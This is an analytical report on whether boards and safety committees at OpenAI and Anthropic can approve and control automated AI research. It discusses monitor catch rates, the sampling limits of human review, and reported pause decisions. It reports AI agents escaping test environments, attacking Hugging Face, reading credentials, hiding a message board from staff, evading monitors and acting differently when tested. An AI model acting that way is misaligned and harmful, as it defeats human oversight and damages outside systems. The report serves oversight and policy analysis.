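If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct piece a probability of about 37 percent, because e^(−0.99) is 0.37. The probability is about 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for a model scoring 0.76. OpenAI's models began producing what Jakub Pachocki called groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when the score fell to about 0.76, though these gains in probability look modest. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will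 be. An approver could use the score to anticipate new capabilities, but she would still have to find out what they were.

OpenAI's perplexity scores improved steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful design contributions to its latest models. METR, by contrast, attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Both can be right, because they studied different companies and perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. An approver at one company shouldn't assume that the finding about the other applies to her own.

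Perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining, which is a serious gap. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI taught its models to reason through problems at length, which made them far more capable. An approver who watched only perplexity would have missed that improvement.

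The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artifact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text, which can change the score without changing the model's ability. Outsiders can't rerun the test without OpenAI's private code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that other laboratories' figures are not available.

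### Whether people can still check the agents

Anthropic's most extensive evidence on its agents' behavior comes from automated monitors. One checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform, usually within seconds, before the agent can carry it out. It analyzed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. A second monitor looks at actions afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

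One in 47,000 comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month. If all of them were harmful and the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions, it missed about 1,100. If it catches only half, it missed about 21,000. The blocking rate is the same in both cases, so an approver can't use it to judge how well the agents behave. She would need tests in which staff plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches.

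Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way. On 30 November OpenAI said more generally that models had become "increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models' alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test.

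Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), thinks this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they did. He believes recent incidents show the danger is more than theoretical. An approver who shares his view can't treat an agent's own report of its experiments as reliable evidence.

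People can still read the agents' code, but they struggle to keep up. By June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If agents write it ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, and review takes about 70 percent of that. The company then has a strong reason to automate review as well.

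HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic already has Claude review all proposed code changes. An automated reviewer can read every line without getting tired, but it may overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

### Expertise, time and staff

The approvers who know the research best are executives. KSL's November report names McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a post he has apparently returned to after Jared Kaplan took it over from him in 2024. McCandlish has full access to the company's data, and even he wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up its research.

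OpenAI's SSC has the most relevant expertise of the part-time bodies, since Kolter and Christiano both specialize in AI. Its other known members, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer, can contribute on security and on what the company's agreements require.

None of Anthropic's four trustees is an AI researcher by profession. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, an economist, are used to judging quantitative evidence and could probably have spotted the problems with the February survey. But the Trust lost its AI safety specialist when Christiano left in 2024. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee come from the drug industry and general business. Dario Amodei knows the research best of Anthropic's directors, but the others may have to refuse his plans.

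Neither company appears to publish how often these bodies meet. Most of their members have other demanding jobs, and Anthropic's Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR met with it frequently over the 11 weeks, and METR thought they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. A trustee is unlikely to get nearly as much of their time and might not notice a mistake they had both made.

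Staff of their own would help the part-time approvers, but there is little public evidence that they have any. OpenAI's nonprofit can borrow engineers from the for-profit, who would then be checking their own employer's work. Anthropic's trustees can request resources for their work. They can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, which is the clearest right any of these bodies has to a second opinion. A right to commission tests before a project starts, with a budget that management can't cut, would be more useful for approving research.

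### Five thousand hours of review a day

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A billion decisions in the month is roughly 1,000 per agent per day. Most must have been trivial, such as which file to open.

If only one of those thousand was consequential, such as which training method to try next, and a person needed ten minutes to review it, reviewing all the consequential decisions would take 5,000 hours a day. That would occupy 625 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Five committee members who each gave eight hours a month could review 240 of the month's 900,000 consequential decisions.

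Approval therefore has to cover classes of work. A committee could, for example, let agents run experiments on up to 100 chips each for up to seven days, with monitoring on and no access to the monitors' code. The company would need new approval to exceed those limits or to use the agents' results in a large training run. The committee should also limit the total computing power, because a thousand experiments just under the limit could together use as much as a large run.

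The approval should also lapse if the evidence behind it changes. The committee might require a new decision if monitors caught fewer than 95 percent of planted harmful actions, or if the share of research that AI leads passed 40 percent. At Anthropic that share grew by a little over four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate it would reach 40 percent in December, so the committee would have to decide again within months.

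### Sampling in other industries

Defenders of company boards can reply that no board reads everything, and that boards rely on samples and on experts who know how to choose the samples. A bank's directors don't review every loan, and a drug company's directors don't examine every patient.

Random sampling works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one in 100 of the agents' consequential decisions were seriously wrong, a random sample of 240 would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, the chance would fall to 2.4 percent, even though the agents would be making three seriously wrong decisions a day. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, people would have to review about 30,000 decisions, which would take 5,000 hours.

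A bank can usually survive three bad loans a day, because the loss on each is limited and borrowers mostly default for separate reasons. But many loans can go bad together, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis. AI agents are more likely than borrowers to fail together, because thousands of them may run on the same model. If they share a flaw and the company trains its next model on their results, that model may have the flaw too.

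If an agent has sabotaged a training method, the method may look like a success until well after the company has built on it, whereas a bank finds out that a borrower deceived its auditor when he stops paying. The agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, while a loan is the same whether or not an auditor selects it for review.

Samples also go out of date much faster in AI research. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. If directors met in October to review a careful sample of agents' work from July, the agents could already be running on a different model. An approval should therefore lapse when a new model takes over the work, and the approver should see a fresh sample before renewing it.

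## What the bodies did when safety was costly

Approvers who know enough to refuse may still approve when a refusal would stop a launch, upset investors or lose the company its lead over a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced such decisions since 2023. In each case, it matters whether management wanted to stop or an approver forced it to.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 apparently acted on longstanding concerns rather than in response to one dangerous experiment. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did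 not always tell the truth. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that former directors and an employee also testified that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes.

Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit governance, who answered that a board can't accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The expert had to assume that Molo's facts were true, so his answer doesn't establish what happened. If Molo is right, a chief executive avoided an internal review by saying that it wasn't required. A research team could avoid the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the same way, by describing a month of unattended work as routine.

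The board clearly acted against management's will, but employees' threats to leave helped to reverse its decision within five days.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a training run and gives employees far more reason to revolt. The crisis therefore doesn't show that management would defy every order from a board. But a board enforces its smaller orders through its power to dismiss whoever ignores them, and a chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another.

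### Two delays and a postponed open model

OpenAI's next board created the SSC, which has formally requested two delays. The reasons for them remain unexplained. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said in an Associated Press interview carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB that its remit ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health. If both delays concerned mental health, they would show that management accepts the committee's decisions about products, but they would be weaker evidence that it accepts decisions about research.

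One delay from that period is public. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. He said his staff needed more time to test "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that this model "can't be deprecated". Waiting was unusually valuable because OpenAI can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

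This may have been one of Kolter's two delays, or Altman may have decided on it alone. Altman's announcement could have been the same in either case.

### Late tests and late appointments at Anthropic

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully met the first version of its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Staff had finished one set of tests three days late, and the company had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests. It also found that standard techniques might have slightly improved its models' performance in some tests. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

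The last of these lapses is the most serious, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make the model look further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic found and published the problems itself, which reflects well on its staff. But correcting them required little sacrifice, so the episode doesn't show whether the board or the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would have delayed a valuable model.

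The Long-Term Benefit Trust was also slow to use its main power. Time reported in May 2024 that the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors and would be able to elect a majority by that November. It chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Its appointees became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, about 17 months after the date Time had given.

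The Trust's delay in appointing a majority of the board may have a harmless explanation, since good directors are hard to find and the trustees changed several times. But because of the delay, the Trust's appointees were still a minority in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy that was supposed to make it stop. They became a majority two months later.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

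The original RSP required Anthropic to have matching safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause. It added the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that Anthropic described as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments.

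The old policy had worked in at least one case. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. The company reported that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the policy. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

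This ambiguity is a good reason to distrust the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause. Anthropic wrote that it had added the safeguards whenever it was unsure, so the policy still worked inside the company. The ambiguity mainly made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

The second reason was that the US government had moved slowly on safety and had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to meet the policy's higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. If Anthropic had kept its old promise and built a model that needed such protection, it would have had to stop while its rivals continued.

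Critics can use the third reason against the company. A promise to pause matters most when the safeguards don't exist, and that is when Anthropic expected the promise to be too hard to keep. Anthropic answered that it was being open about the problem and changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It could have made compliance easy by defining those levels loosely, and it deserves some credit for not doing so, but the public still lost the promise of a pause.

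Chris Painter of METR worried in Time that, without a fixed tripwire, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Frequent Risk Reports partly address this concern, but someone still has to decide whether a report's findings are bad enough to justify stopping.

The board must approve any change to the policy, so an internal body took part in the decision to loosen it. The Trust's advice on the change isn't public. A lot of money depended on Anthropic being able to keep going. Before its listing, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and investors might have paid less for a company that had promised to stop.

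### Mythos, the summer pause and the prospectus

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from general release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited rollout.

This is the best example of the Trust influencing a decision that cost money, since Anthropic gave up some sales while it waited. But there is no sign that the trustees talked management out of a wider release. The founders also felt ahead of their competitors at the time, as Stavros Gadinis observed, so they probably expected to lose less by waiting than they would have in a close race. Limiting the release also didn't stop Anthropic's own researchers from using the model.

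That summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a closed environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In August Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It isn't publicly clear whether the board or the Trust asked for this pause. Companies often stop work after an accident to find out what went wrong, and management has its own reasons to do so.

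Anthropic's prospectus in October gave investors an idea of how much a longer pause might cost. Anthropic tied its business to recursive self-improvement and ruled out slowing down alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company also played down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate how cautious the company would be. But investors could reasonably complain if the company later accepted large costs that it had played down before they bought shares.

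The financial figures help explain the pressure. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second, and Mowshowitz considered this disappointing. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a pause of a few months, but it would struggle to pay for the computing if its growth stopped for years.

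Dario Amodei announced a pause in releases on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. Investors punished the company little, if at all, and three days later the shares were trading 46 percent above the offer price. Amodei would ordinarily be the person an approver has to overrule, so a pause he announced himself doesn't show whether the Trust or the board could have forced one on him.

### A delay at the government's request

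In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay its next generation of models, and OpenAI agreed. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before release.

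This case is more informative than most of the pauses because OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred to release sooner. But the request came from outside, and OpenAI expected to wait only weeks. It also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it wanted to help design the permanent process.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. A longer pause would have delayed tests of unreleased models. Within days the agents broke out again and attacked Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. They also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain.

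OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board in May but did not understand what it meant. They erased it in July as a side effect of rebuilding the crashed server. One employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while". OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced days before the attack that he was leaving.

Employees decided to resume. It still isn't clear what the SSC knew by then, and there is no sign that it ordered anything before the attack. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. That gives the committee a chance to learn what happened, but a say over the restart on 7 July would have been much more useful.

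Senator Josh Hawley has since called the continued testing "reckless" and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. In California's lawsuit over the hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that he appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

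The lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI told the public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI was also late to disclose an incident involving Medicare, the US government's health insurance program. Some delay is reasonable while a company fixes a flaw or warns the people affected. The SSC may have learned of incidents long before the public did, but if it relied on the managers who were slow to disclose them, it may have learned late too.

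### The August pause and the release of Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had critical cybersecurity capabilities. It promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required, and it told the White House about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly a first for a leading AI laboratory. Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some training for two weeks.

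OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making its training safer. Outside experts estimated that the computing for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Either sum is trivial for a company that investors had valued at $852 billion in March. The new safeguards may cost much more over time, because they increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20 percent. If this increase applied to all training and the computing budget stayed the same, OpenAI would have to do about 17 percent less training.

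The pause also slowed research rather than stopping it, since researchers apparently moved some of their work to unrestricted models. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that "neither is stopping".

Experts had mixed views of the new safeguards. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR.AI, thought they were probably enough to keep the current generation of agents from causing harm, if OpenAI implemented them well. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that "pacing buys time, not safety" and that a company can't improvise a good strategy in a crisis. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes both. Not For Private Gain made a similar complaint because OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for the Critical level when Astra reached it.

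OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. The company called Astra its most capable broadly deployed model. Altman said the release had taken longer than he hoped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the US government had examined the model beforehand and asked for no changes (The Next Web, 2026).

OpenAI presumably had the SSC's clearance to release Astra, since TechCrunch reported in September that the committee had the final say. But it isn't publicly known whether the committee voted, attached conditions or simply raised no objection. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, six days too late to take part in the decision. By then, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI didn't respond when reporters asked about his views.

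The committee may have had to choose between cost and safety in this release. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumor that Astra uses a technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true and the committee knew about the technique, it accepted less monitoring of a model that had just reached OpenAI's highest level of danger. It could have had good reasons, such as strong limits on what the released version is allowed to do. Those limits would be less reassuring for research inside the company, where agents may have more access.

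### The September pause and the shelved model

The next pause began on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and reported no escape route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

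The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI told the public on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training its most advanced models. It described the restart as the company's own decision and apparently didn't say who approved it. The SSC may have reviewed the fixes, but neither the Tribune's report nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), mentions the committee.

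Outsiders didn't confirm that it was safe to resume either. On 22 October METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. If OpenAI had needed an outside reviewer's agreement before restarting, someone would have had to check them first.

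During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to meet its safety requirements. The timing was embarrassing, because its annual developers' conference was the next day. But OpenAI had other models to sell, so this was an easier test than canceling its only new model of the year would have been. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, that OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that more models were on the way.

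Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the company wants internal development to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This suggests that a model can fall short of the standard for release and still be acceptable for some internal work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra's release doesn't settle whether it may keep working as a research agent, which is the more important decision for automated research.

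There is no public evidence that Christiano or the committee asked for the September pause or the canceled release. Both came within three weeks of his arrival, but OpenAI had already slowed Astra in August without him. Because Jain is a manager, her explanation is evidence that management accepted the cancellation, but it doesn't show whether management or the committee proposed it.

### Looking for a stop that management opposed

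Anyone relying on the SSC or the Trust to control automated research needs to know whether it can make the company stop when the chief executive wants to continue. A pause shows only that the company can stop. Neither company appears to have a documented case in which an internal body halted research against management's will and the halt lasted.

The 2023 dismissal is the clearest case of directors overruling management, but the directors lost. Kolter's two delays lasted, but they concerned releases, and since he met no pushback, management may have been willing to wait anyway. OpenAI openly disliked the June delay and accepted it, but the request came from the government. In the Mythos case, the trustees and management seem to have agreed.

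The lack of a documented clash with management is weak evidence against these bodies, because a strong approver may rarely have to fight. If managers expect the committee to refuse a reckless plan, they won't propose it, and the public will see only voluntary caution. Suppose a strong committee would win a public fight with management in 10 percent of years, and a weak one in 1 percent. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw a year without such a win, should lower the chance that the committee is strong only from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

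One documented win would raise it to about 91 percent. The companies could therefore resolve much of the doubt by publishing what management asked for in past disputes, when the approver objected, and what management did next. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC required safeguards or held up releases. The most useful disclosure would be of a training run, or a larger computing budget for research agents, that the chief executive wanted and the committee refused.
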